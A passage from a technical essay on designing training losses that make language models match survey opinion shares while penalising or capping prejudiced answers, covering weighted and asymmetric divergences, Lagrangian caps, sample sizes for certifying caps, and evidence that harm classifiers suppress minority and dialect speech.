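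Each bracket is positive unless q(i) equals p(i), when it is zero, so no choice of positive weights can move the minimum. If all the weights are 1, the extra terms cancel and the loss is ordinary forward KL. Developers can also train with this weighted generalised KL on one respondent at a time. Holzmann and Klar describe the corresponding score, which Pelenis proposed in 2014. For a respondent who chose answer y, it is

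−w(y) log q(y) − w(y) + Σ w(i) q(i)

The last term penalises the model for the probability it gives to heavily weighted answers, whichever answer the respondent chose. This offsets the incentive to overstate that probability.

However, the weight makes errors on D count more in both directions. With a weight of 5, D's term is 0.25 if the model gives D 2% of the time and 0.08 if it gives D 14% of the time, although both are six points from the survey's 8%. To punish overproduction more, the designer can apply the weight only when q(D) exceeds p(D), which changes the two values to 0.05 and 0.08. The loss stays smooth because the slope of D's term is zero when q(D) equals p(D). This version requires the survey share p(D), so it doesn't work on individual respondents' answers.

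Another approach leaves forward KL alone and adds a penalty on the excess:

KL(p||q) + λ max(0, q(D) − p(D))

The penalty is zero when D's probability is at or below its survey share, so the loss is still lowest when the model matches the survey. A penalty on all of D's probability would shift that minimum. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, forward KL is 0.053 when D is at 2% and 0.017 when D is at 14%. Setting λ to 1 raises the loss at 14% to 0.077. If several answers are harmful, the designer should penalise each one's excess separately, since otherwise the model could offset overproducing one prejudice by underproducing another.

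These differences matter only when the model can't match the survey. Suppose it can't distinguish C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, from D, so it has to give both the same probability.

| Loss | D, if the model can match the survey | C and D, if they must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 8% | 11.5% each |
| Weighted forward KL, weight 5 | 30.3% | 20.8% each |
| Weighted reverse KL, weight 5 | 3.6% | 4.8% each |
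| Weighted generalised KL, weight 5 | 8% | 9.3% each |
| Forward KL plus excess penalty, λ = 2 | 8% | 8% each |

Weighted generalised KL moves the compromise towards D's true share, and the excess penalty moves it all the way there. The model then gives C only about half as often as the public does, because anything that lowers D's share also lowers C's.

The two losses differ more when the model has to give the same answers for several populations. In the earlier example, 30% of people in one country and 1% in another hold a view, and forward KL leads the model to express it 15.5% of the time. Weighted generalised KL gives the same 15.5% however large the weight is. An excess penalty with λ = 2 lowers it to 8.1%, because at 15.5% the model overproduces the view relative to the second country.

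Proper losses can favour some errors over others even without weights. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove this for many common losses in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*. For example, log loss favours a bell curve with twice the true variance over one with half the true variance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the squared cumulative loss to continuous outcomes, favours the narrower curve. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under log loss than under CRPS.

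Buchweitz and colleagues' theorems concern the spread of numerical forecasts, so they don't directly show what happens to one answer in a poll. We can calculate that for forward KL, which has the same asymmetries as log loss. With D at 8%, forward KL penalises overproduction more than underproduction if the two errors are equal ratios, but less if they are equal percentage points. Doubling D to 16% gives a loss of 0.028, while halving it to 4% gives 0.016. Raising D by four points, to 12%, gives only 0.008, half as much as lowering it by four. A designer who calls a loss "asymmetric" should therefore specify whether "equal errors" means equal ratios or equal percentage points.

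### Charging for direction on an ordered scale

An ordinary Wasserstein distance penalises moving probability from C to D as much as moving it from D to C. In *Optimal Transport Divergences induced by Scoring Functions*, Pesenti and Vanduffel (2023) study penalties that depend on direction, motivated partly by finance, where a decision-maker may give losses more weight than equally large gains. They prove that for a broad family of such penalties, the optimal transport plan between two distributions on a line still matches them in order, the lowest tenth of one with the lowest tenth of the other and so on up the scale, so the calculation stays simple.

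In their basic version, the penalty per unit of distance is α in one direction and 1 − α in the other. With α = 0.9, a model whose answers are too far towards the hostile end of our scale receives nine times the penalty of one whose answers are equally far towards the favourable end. But this ratio applies at every boundary, so moving eight points from B to C would be penalised nine times as heavily as moving them from C to B, although both views are lawful.

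The designer can avoid this by making only the boundary between C and D asymmetric. The cost there is

9 × max(0, q(D) − p(D)) + max(0, p(D) − q(D))

and the other two boundaries keep their ordinary cost. Turning eight points of C into D now costs 0.72, up from 0.08. Turning all of D into C still costs 0.08, and turning all of C into B still costs 0.15. The minimum stays at the survey shares because any mismatch still costs something.

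The developer must again train on the full shares of answers to each question. With the ninefold penalty at every boundary, training on one respondent at a time would teach the model to always answer A. At the boundary between A and B, for instance, half the respondents are on each side, and the penalty for being more hostile than one half is nine times the penalty for being more favourable than the other.

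### When the true share is uncertain

So far we have treated 8% as the exact share of people who would choose D, but a survey only estimates that share. Because of this uncertainty, an asymmetric loss lowers the probability the model gives to D.

Suppose each percentage point of overproduction costs nine times as much as a point of underproduction. Raising q(D) slightly costs 9 units if the true share is below q(D) and saves 1 unit if it is above. The model breaks even when

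9 × P(true share < q(D)) = P(true share > q(D))

This happens when there is a 10% chance that the true share is below q(D), so the best value is the 10th percentile of the shares that are plausible given the survey. Pesenti and Vanduffel give the general form of this result. If the loss penalises overproduction r times as heavily as underproduction, the best value is the 100/(1 + r) percentile. Equal penalties give the median, and a ratio of 4 gives the 20th percentile.

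The next table assumes that every share from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the survey.

| Respondents who chose D | Observed share | Best share, equal costs | Best share, overproduction nine times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 8.3% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |

The observed shares are nearly the same in all three rows, but the model expresses the prejudice 4.2% of the time in one row and 7.0% in another, only because some samples are smaller. If a developer trains a model to represent demographic groups this way, small groups will appear less prejudiced than large ones even if their true opinions are identical. A researcher comparing the groups could easily mistake this for a real difference in opinion.

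The result for 12 respondents also depends heavily on the starting assumption, which treats high and low shares as equally plausible. This is why the figure under equal penalties, 12.6%, is well above the observed share of 1 in 12. Replacing this assumption with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, lowers the asymmetric figure from 4.2% to 2.5% for 1 of 12 respondents, but only from 5.5% to 5.1% for 8 of 100.

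A developer may produce this shift without intending to. Suppose the training data contain many small samples from the same population, and the model has to give one answer distribution for all of them. If each sample has 12 people and the true share choosing D is 8%, nobody chooses D in 37% of the samples. The 10th percentile of the observed shares is then zero, so a linear penalty nine times larger for overproducing D than for underproducing it trains the model never to give D. With 100 people per sample, the 10th percentile is 5%.

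The shape of the loss determines how far the best share shifts. If the designer squares the errors before applying the ninefold penalty, the best share for 8 of 100 respondents is about 6.6% instead of 5.5%. Weighted generalised KL doesn't lower D. It is a Bregman divergence, and Pesenti and Vanduffel recall the standard result that the best share under such a divergence is the mean of the plausible shares. For 8 of 100 respondents, that mean is 8.8%, whatever the weight. Weighted generalised KL is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants accuracy on D without a hidden adjustment for uncertainty.

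Some uncertainty comes from changes after the survey rather than from sampling. Buchweitz and colleagues show that a forecaster who expects the target distribution to shift can sometimes improve their expected score by departing from the training distribution, even under a proper loss. With a bell curve and log loss, if the variance is equally likely to double or halve, the best forecast has a variance 25% larger than in the training data. This hedge widens the forecast, whereas our asymmetric penalty always lowers D.

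An asymmetric loss is a poor way to make a prejudice rare when the survey has measured its frequency well. To bring D down to 1% when 8 of 100 respondents chose it, the designer would have to penalise overproduction about a million times as heavily as underproduction. With 1,000 respondents, even the ninefold penalty lowers D by only one percentage point.

### Scores that focus on rare answers

Forecasters have several proper scoring rules that emphasise rare outcomes, and two of them adapt the log score. Allen (2023) explains both in *Weighted scoringRules*, which describes software for computing them. The conditional likelihood score counts only outcomes in a chosen region and measures how well the forecast divides its probability among them. If the region is C and D, the score for a respondent who chose D is −log[q(D)/(q(C) + q(D))]. A model that gives C 1.5% of the time and D 0.8% gets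 the best possible average score because the ratio between them is right, even though it gives each view only a tenth as often as people do.

The censored likelihood score adds a charge for getting the region's total wrong. If the region is D alone, the score is −log q(D) for a respondent who chose D and −log(1 − q(D)) for anyone else. This is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question about whether the respondent chose D. It ignores how the model divides the rest among A, B and C, so the developer should add it to ordinary cross-entropy instead of replacing it. If the developer adds γ times the censored score, the slope for D's logit becomes

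(1 + γ) × (q(D) − p(D))

With γ = 4, the push on D is five times as strong as before in both directions, and the optimum is still 8%. In our example where C and D must be equal, each gets about 9.3%, the same as with weighted generalised KL.

For ordered answers, forecasters use the threshold-weighted CRPS. On a survey scale it corresponds to the squared cumulative loss with a weight on each boundary:

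Σ w(k) [F_q(k) − F_p(k)]²

A weight of 5 on the boundary between C and D raises the loss for turning all of D into C from 0.0064 to 0.032, while the loss for turning all of C into B stays at 0.0225. Unlike weighting the log score by outcome, this weighting is safe, because the weight depends only on the boundary and is the same whichever answer the respondent gave.

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) recommend in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that the users of a forecast, rather than the forecaster, should ideally choose the weights. Similarly, someone outside the training team could set the weights on harmful answers before seeing any model's scores.

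Weighted scores may not be the best way to compare finished models. In some of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, statistical tests using the ordinary log score were much better at identifying the correct forecast than tests using weighted scores, even when the weights concentrated on extreme outcomes. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting is meant to ignore performance outside the region of interest, so a forecast can win by being good within it. Their argument is sound for a user who cares only about extremes. Our designer also cares whether the model preserves C, so the ordinary log score and a separate check on D's share seem more suitable.

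### What happens in training

No published work seems to test these losses on opinion data. None of the survey experiments described so far penalises overproducing a labelled answer more than underproducing it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with Asian public opinion, uses measures such as Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, which ignore whether an answer is harmful. We derived the shares above mathematically for an invented question, and a real model may not reach them.

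The closest experimental evidence comes from wind forecasts. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead. The goal was better forecasts of winds above 12.5 metres per second, which made up about 2.5% of the training data. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, and tail calibrated if its predictions also match how often extreme events happen and how severe they are. The ordinary models were reasonably well calibrated overall but not in the tail, and more flexible neural networks did not fix this.

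Wessel and colleagues then added one of three terms to the ordinary CRPS: the threshold-weighted CRPS, a direct penalty on poor tail calibration, or one on poor overall calibration. None of these terms would move the optimum if the model could represent the true distribution. The table compares the results for a simple statistical model with training on CRPS alone, and positive numbers are improvements.

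| Measure | Threshold-weighted CRPS added | Tail calibration penalty added | Overall calibration penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail calibration | +44.8% | +65.4% | −10.5% |
| Overall calibration | −13.6% | −187.2% | +17.1% |
| Ordinary CRPS | −0.1% | −4.8% | −0.3% |

The tail penalty improved tail calibration most but made overall calibration nearly three times as bad. The weighted score achieved about two thirds of that improvement and worsened overall calibration much less, while the penalty on overall calibration made tail calibration slightly worse. The baseline was already well calibrated overall, so the absolute declines in overall calibration were smaller than the relative changes suggest. All three terms penalised errors in either direction, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty on overproduction alone.

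Wessel and colleagues also tried a version of the tail penalty that scored only the severity of extreme winds, not how often the model predicted them. It improved the predicted severities but severely worsened every other measure. The conditional likelihood score also ignores frequency, which is a reason to prefer the censored score for opinions. A developer who tries the censored score should start with a small γ and check C's share as well as D's, because a model that can't separate the two views will become more accurate on D by becoming less accurate on C.

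## Can the share of harmful views be capped outright?

An asymmetric loss leaves a well-measured prejudice near its survey share, and a penalty reduces it by an amount that varies with the divergence and the question. A designer who wants a model to deny a minority equal rights no more than 1% of the time can state that limit directly, as a hard cap:

minimise D(p, q) subject to h ≤ e

Here D(p, q) is a divergence, h is the model's total probability on harmful answers, and e is the cap. If the share of harmful answers in the survey is below e, the cap has no effect and the best model matches the survey.

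### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose the model has a separate logit for each option, so that it can produce any distribution. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence then all have the same solution, because we can write each of them as

Σ p(i) f(q(i)/p(i))

For forward KL, f(t) is −log t, and for reverse KL it is t log t. Statisticians call divergences of this form f-divergences. In all three cases f is strictly convex, meaning its curve bends upwards everywhere. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f over several ratios is higher than f of the average ratio, unless the ratios are all equal.

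Let P be the harmful answers' total survey share. The proof has two steps:

1. Hold h fixed. Among the harmful answers, the average of q(i)/p(i), weighted by p(i), is h/P. Their part of the divergence is therefore at least P f(h/P), and it is that low only if every harmful answer has the same ratio. The same argument applies to the other answers, whose average ratio is (1 − h)/(1 − P).
2. Now vary h. The divergence is P f(h/P) + (1 − P) f((1 − h)/(1 − P)), which is lowest at h = P and rises steadily as h falls below P. If P is above the cap, the best permitted value of h is e.

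The best model therefore multiplies every harmful answer's share by e/P and every other share by (1 − e)/(1 − P). On our invented question about a religious minority, a 1% cap on D (no equal rights) changes the survey shares from (0.50, 0.27, 0.15, 0.08) to (0.538, 0.291, 0.161, 0.010). Filtering is the same as setting the cap to zero. *Updating Probabilities* credits Csiszár (1975) with a more general result for reverse KL. That result covers several events with fixed probabilities, so it would also apply to separate caps on different prejudices.

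Losses outside this family distribute the seven points differently. As calculated earlier, the Wasserstein distance puts them all on C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, which gives (0.50, 0.27, 0.22, 0.01). Squared error, which some of the reinforcement-learning rewards minimise, adds 2.3 points to each of A, B and C, raising C to 17.3%, slightly more than under KL.

With a cap, the direction of KL matters only if something else also constrains the model. For example, if the model has to give the same answers for two countries, the two directions average the countries' shares differently, and the cap then applies to that average. If the model can't tell C from D and has to give both the same probability, a 1% cap on D also limits C to 1%, whichever direction the developer chose.

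### Finding the penalty that meets the cap

For multiple-choice questions, a developer can train directly on the capped shares. For free text, there are too many possible answers to write out a target. Developers then usually turn the cap into a penalty and adjust its weight during training. The combined loss, called the Lagrangian, is

D(p, q) + λ(h − e)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. At the solution, λ equals the price of moving probability off D, as defined earlier for penalties. For a 1% cap on our question, this is

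forward KL: 0.08/0.01 − 0.92/0.99 = 7.07

reverse KL: log(0.08/0.01) − log(0.92/0.99) = 2.15

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the multiplier a "shadow price" for harmfulness. In our example, raising the cap from 1% to 1.1% would lower forward KL by about 0.007, or 7.07 times the change in the cap.

The usual training procedure finds λ by trial and error:

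1. Set λ to zero.
2. Train the model for a while to reduce D(p, q) + λh.
3. Estimate h from the model's answers.
4. Add η(h − e) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace a negative result with zero.
5. Return to step 2.

If D is above the cap, λ rises and the next round of training pushes D down harder. If D is below the cap, λ falls.

This procedure can easily overshoot. Suppose η is 100, the loss uses reverse KL, and the model fully adapts to each new λ. In the first round, D's share exceeds the cap by seven points, so λ jumps from 0 to 7 and the share drops to 0.008%. The share is now less than one point below the cap, so λ can fall by at most 1 per round, and D takes six more rounds to get back above 0.9%. With η at 10, D's share doesn't overshoot, but it is still 2.2% after four updates.

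A real network also responds to λ with a delay, so λ may keep rising after it is already high enough. Sampling noise moves λ too. If a model gives D 1% of the time, about half of all batches of 64 answers contain no D, which lowers λ, while a single D makes the batch share 1.6%, which raises it. These movements affect D's share less under forward KL than under reverse KL. If λ is 0.5 too high, D settles at 0.94% under forward KL and 0.61% under reverse KL. Under total variation, no penalty weight holds D at 1%, so D's share may keep switching between its survey value and zero during training.

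Chittepu and colleagues avoid this back-and-forth by leaving the language model unchanged. They prove that, with a reverse KL penalty, the expected cost of the best distribution never rises as λ increases, so they can find the right λ by binary search, using sampled responses to a small set of prompts. They then choose among the model's responses based on reward minus λ times cost. They warn that the result may be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send.

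Picking the highest-scoring response works for finding the most helpful answer, but not for reproducing survey shares. Instead, the software could sample from a model that matches the survey, keep a random 11.6% of its D answers, and draw again whenever it discards one. This gives exactly the capped shares above. The 11.6% is exp(−2.15), the factor that the reverse KL multiplier applies to D.

### What existing methods cap

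Research on constrained training for language models mostly concerns helpful assistants, not survey matching. It builds on Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. It then trains the language model to maximise the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit.

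Limiting the average cost remains the usual choice. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same constraint, estimating the cost from several responses to each prompt in a batch. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with neural networks, so they and many others limit the expected cost. Their method needs two trained models instead of Safe RLHF's three, and they prove bounds on how far the result can violate the limit.

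A limit on average cost does not cap how often a model gives harmful answers, because very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, where a positive cost means a response is unsafe. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response is unsafe. On our question, if D had a cost of 5 and every other answer a cost of −1, a model could deny the minority equal rights in a sixth of its answers and still meet that limit.

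Peng and colleagues replace negative costs with zero, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. In one experiment they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made it no safer, while training with their modified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. However, their constraint amounts to a cap of zero, which a softmax model can't meet exactly, so in principle λ would keep rising as long as training continued.

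To cap D at 1% of answers, the designer can give D a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0, then limit the average cost to 0.01. The average cost is the share of answers that are D. This requires a classifier that labels each response as harmful or not, whereas Safe RLHF learns costs largely from comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that a cost model trained on comparisons may score a safe response as unsafe just because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. Applied to opinions, such a model might penalise C for being less favourable to the minority than B.

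Counting every harmful answer as 1 ignores differences in severity. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, the trained model would reach or exceed each level of harm no more often than the reference model does. It then couldn't make up for a few more calls for violence by giving fewer mild insults. The constraint used in training is weaker, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. The method still produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, including on a test unlike the training data. If harm scores are only 0 or 1, the comparison reduces to the share of harmful answers, so it adds nothing to an ordinary cap.

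### An average cap or a cap on each question

Even with costs of 0 and 1, an average cap lets the model put most of the harmful probability it is allowed on a few questions. Suppose a survey has ten questions, each with one harmful answer. On one question, 60% of people choose the harmful answer, and on each of the other nine, 2% do. The table shows the model that minimises the average divergence under each kind of cap.

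| Harmful answer's survey share | Cap of 1% on each question | Average cap of 1%, forward KL | Average cap of 1%, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (one question) | 1% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| 2% (each of nine questions) | 1% | 0.24% | 0.13% |

All three models give harmful answers 1% of the time overall. Under the average cap, the popular prejudice gets about eight times the intended share, because pushing it down to 1% would increase the divergence more than suppressing the rare ones further. The direction of KL also matters again, since the same λ now applies to every question. A designer worried about the total number of harmful answers might accept this, but ensuring that no user faces a high risk on any topic requires a separate cap for each question.

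Averaging over groups has the same weakness. If prompts name each of 22 groups equally often, a model could deny equal rights in 22% of its answers as one group and never as any other, and still average 1%. A cap for each group prevents this. The developer can check such a cap from the model's answers alone, so it works even for groups the survey barely reached. But Wu and Bodhwani note that the usual weighted average over groups isn't valid when groups overlap. A developer who has checked prompts naming women and prompts naming Muslims can't combine the two results into a rate for Muslim women.

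### How many samples certify a cap

Training towards a cap doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore train the model with a stricter limit than the real one, then use prompts kept out of training to calculate an upper confidence bound on its average harm score. If the bound is above the real limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This follows the Seldonian framework, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as letting users specify constraints such as a probability of harm of at most 5%.

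In 30 runs with a small Qwen model, every model passed the test and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. With a Llama model and five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. Each of these comparisons was a single run. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Their bound uses Student's t-test. Like the standard interval described earlier, it gives an upper bound of zero if D never appears in the sample, even when the sample has only ten answers. They also mention Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this error but would need about 15,000 answers with no D to certify a 1% cap.

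An exact calculation requires far fewer answers. If a model gives D with probability h, the chance that n independent answers include no D is (1 − h)^n. This chance falls to 5% when h is about 3/n, so if n answers include no D, the developer can be 95% confident that h is below about 3/n. For a 1% cap, the developer needs about 300 answers with no D among them.

A model that only just meets the cap will nearly always fail this test, since 300 answers will probably include a few D's. Allowing some D's makes the test less strict but requires more answers:

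| D's allowed | Answers needed for a 1% cap | Highest true share that passes 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.035% |
| 1 | 470 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 0.41% |

Developers should therefore train for a share of harmful views well below the cap they intend to certify. They also have to fix the number of answers in advance, because if they keep sampling until the model passes, they can certify a model whose true share is above the cap.

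Checking a cap on the average takes only 300 answers in total, each to a randomly chosen question. Checking a separate cap on each of 500 questions takes 150,000 answers, or 3.3 million if the developer also checks 22 groups separately on each question. Each test still has a 5% chance of passing a model that is just above the cap, so if the model were just above it on all 500 questions, about 25 violations would go unnoticed. Being 95% confident about all 500 questions at once takes about 920 answers per question.

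For free text, the result also depends on the classifier. If it misses a fifth of the answers that express D, the developer has to show that the flagged share is below 0.8%, which takes about 375 answers with none flagged.

### What a capped model no longer shows

A capped model gives D 1% of the time whether 8, 30 or 60% of people hold that view. The result is therefore robust to sampling error in the survey, but it hides how common the view is. If 3% of people in one country and 30% in another would deny the minority equal rights, the model's answers make the two countries look equally tolerant. If the prejudice doubles between two surveys, retraining on the new one won't change how often the model expresses it.

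A penalty loses less information than a cap. Under reverse KL with λ = 2, D's share falls from 8% to 1.2%, and a reader who knows λ can multiply D's odds by exp(2) to recover the 8%. A reader can't undo a 1% cap this way, because it reduces every survey share above 1% to 1%.

Like filtering, capping a popular prejudice greatly inflates the shares of the other answers, so a user could easily mistake a minority position for the majority view. The developer can publish each capped answer's survey share next to the cap, but only for questions that pollsters have asked.

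## Do these losses suppress legitimate minority and dissenting opinions?

Capping a prejudice need not reduce lawful dissent. When a designer caps only D, the denial of equal rights, the share of C, the lawful view that the programmes should end, rises slightly from 15% to 16.1%. But harm labels can lead to the suppression of legitimate opinions if they are wrong, fall mostly on the opinions of certain groups, or settle a question on which people reasonably disagree. Minority views can also disappear without any harm penalty, as described earlier for reverse KL and for small groups of samples.

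### A classifier that half-suspects a lawful view

Classifiers usually give each text a score between 0 and 1. Suppose one scores D at 0.95, C at 0.3, and A and B at zero, and the developer penalises each answer in proportion to its score s(i):

D(p, q) + λ Σ s(i) q(i)

Under reverse KL, the best model has q(i) ∝ p(i) exp(−λ s(i)). In the table, the developer raises λ until D reaches 1%. Total variation can't hold D at 1%, so its row shows the weights that remove D but not C.

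| What the developer penalises | λ | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (survey shares) | 0 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| D only, reverse KL | 2.15 | 82.9% | 16.1% | 1% |
| Classifier score, reverse KL | 2.4 | 90.3% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Classifier score, forward KL | 7.6 | 94.1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Classifier score, total variation | 1.1 to 3.3 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

When C is mildly suspected of being harmful, reverse KL removes over 40% of it and forward KL removes two thirds. Forward KL suppressed a mislabelled view less than reverse KL did at the same λ, but it needs a larger λ to reduce D to 1%, which also increases the penalty on C. Total variation preserves C when λ is below 3.3 and removes it entirely above that.

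The developer could instead treat only scores above 0.5 as harmful. This protects C on a multiple-choice question. But people express C in many ways in free text, so even if its average score is 0.3, some wordings may score above 0.5 and be suppressed.

A score of 0.3 is not necessarily a mistake either. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on the fraction of annotators who rated each comment as toxic. Such a classifier might score C at 0.3 because three in ten raters consider it harmful. Penalising the score then treats disagreement about whether C is harmful as if everyone agreed it was slightly harmful.

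### How much people disagree about harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement for requests that people might send to an AI system. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing test prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. From these they selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans then rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

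The average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Raters scored prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as crime or harm to children, higher than prompts involving psychological or social harm. An average rating might therefore understate the harm of a prejudiced opinion, which is mostly psychological or social.

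People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Someone's group is therefore a weak predictor of what that person will find harmful.

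Li and colleagues also tested how well models could predict the ratings. When given 100 of one person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 when given the group's average ratings instead. A single harm score discards information about individuals that a model could have learned. The researchers chose prompts to provoke disagreement, so the study doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary text. It also tested requests rather than opinions.

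### When some groups lose more than others

If a flagged view is more common in one group, penalising it removes more of that group's opinion. The next table shows the effect of the reverse KL penalty from above, with the same λ, on two invented groups.

| | Group 1, survey | Group 1, model | Group 2, survey | Group 2, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 75.0% | 88% | 95.7% |
| C | 35% | 23.5% | 7% | 3.7% |
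| D | 10% | 1.4% | 5% | 0.6% |

The penalty removes 20 percentage points of the first group's answers and 7.7 of the second's. More than half of the first group's loss is lawful opinion. A classifier that flagged only D would reduce the losses to 8.8 and 4.4 points. The first group would still lose twice as much, but only because it gives prejudiced answers twice as often.

The groups that lose most may be the ones the harm penalty is supposed to protect, as with the filters for training text described earlier. The early evidence comes from work on detoxification, which reduces how often a model produces abusive language. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. If a text's perplexity doubles, the model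 gives each token about half its previous probability.

One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to guide a form of the steering described earlier. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in what the study calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The difference compounds with each token, so a typical ten-token phrase from the second set became about 1,300 times less likely relative to one from the first.

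Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-Aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. At the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Abusive comments also tend to name the groups they attack, so a classifier learns to treat the names as signs of abuse. Training that relies on these labels makes a model less likely to produce harmless sentences about Muslims as well as attacks on them.

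Welbl and colleagues found similar effects in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In their strictest test, they removed every training document that scored above 0.05 on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, leaving 22% of them. Human raters also judged the filtered model less toxic, but its loss increased most on text about women and ethnic minorities and on African-American English. Of its outputs that the classifier still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". After the strongest treatments, human raters judged most of the outputs with very high toxicity scores to be harmless, so reducing the score further might only have removed more harmless text.

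They also prove that this damage can barely change the average loss. If a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token rises by at most −log(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For example, if a filter rejects 90% of 100-token answers that express C, the loss on those answers rises by at most 0.023 per token, compared with a typical loss of about 2.4. A developer who monitors only the loss on free text could therefore miss that a lawful view has nearly disappeared.

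### Whether current systems still do this

These results concern models from 2021 and earlier, but recent classifiers have similar faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too much counter-speech (text that argues against hatred), but missed hate expressed in coded language. A penalty based on such a service could reduce objections to D without reducing politely worded versions of D.

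Newer moderation systems use language models that read a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs. Some posts used the slur as an insult, and in others members of the targeted group appeared to be using it with pride or affection. The models' agreement with raters from the relevant communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every friendly use as harmful, although its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The other models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer current.

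Reward models may also suppress minority opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied softmax to the rewards that seven open models gave to OpinionQA answers, and compared the resulting shares with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave a similar order across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

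Telling the reward models which group to represent barely changed their rewards. On a separate test, two of the seven gave higher rewards to stereotyped sentences than to ones that contradicted the stereotype, so a reward model can favour stereotypes while underrating a minority's opinions. Most of the data are from 2024.

This ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. If softmax gives fairly even shares, groups whose opinions are evenly split will appear well matched, as Mongolia did in the earlier comparison of stated percentages. Elle also argues that reward models with the same rankings would train language models to the same result. That holds for training on reward alone, but the sizes of the rewards also matter when the usual KL penalty is added.

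The evidence on dialect in reward models is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on texts that software had translated into African American Language. The models' accuracy at predicting human preferences fell by four percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of them. All 17 gave the original texts higher rewards than the translations. But on pairs written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translations may explain part of the results for the translated texts.

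None of these studies trained a model on survey shares with a harm penalty. They show that the labels such a penalty would use are often unreliable for minority speech, but the size of the effect on opinions like C is unknown.

### Is voicing prejudice worse than losing dissent?

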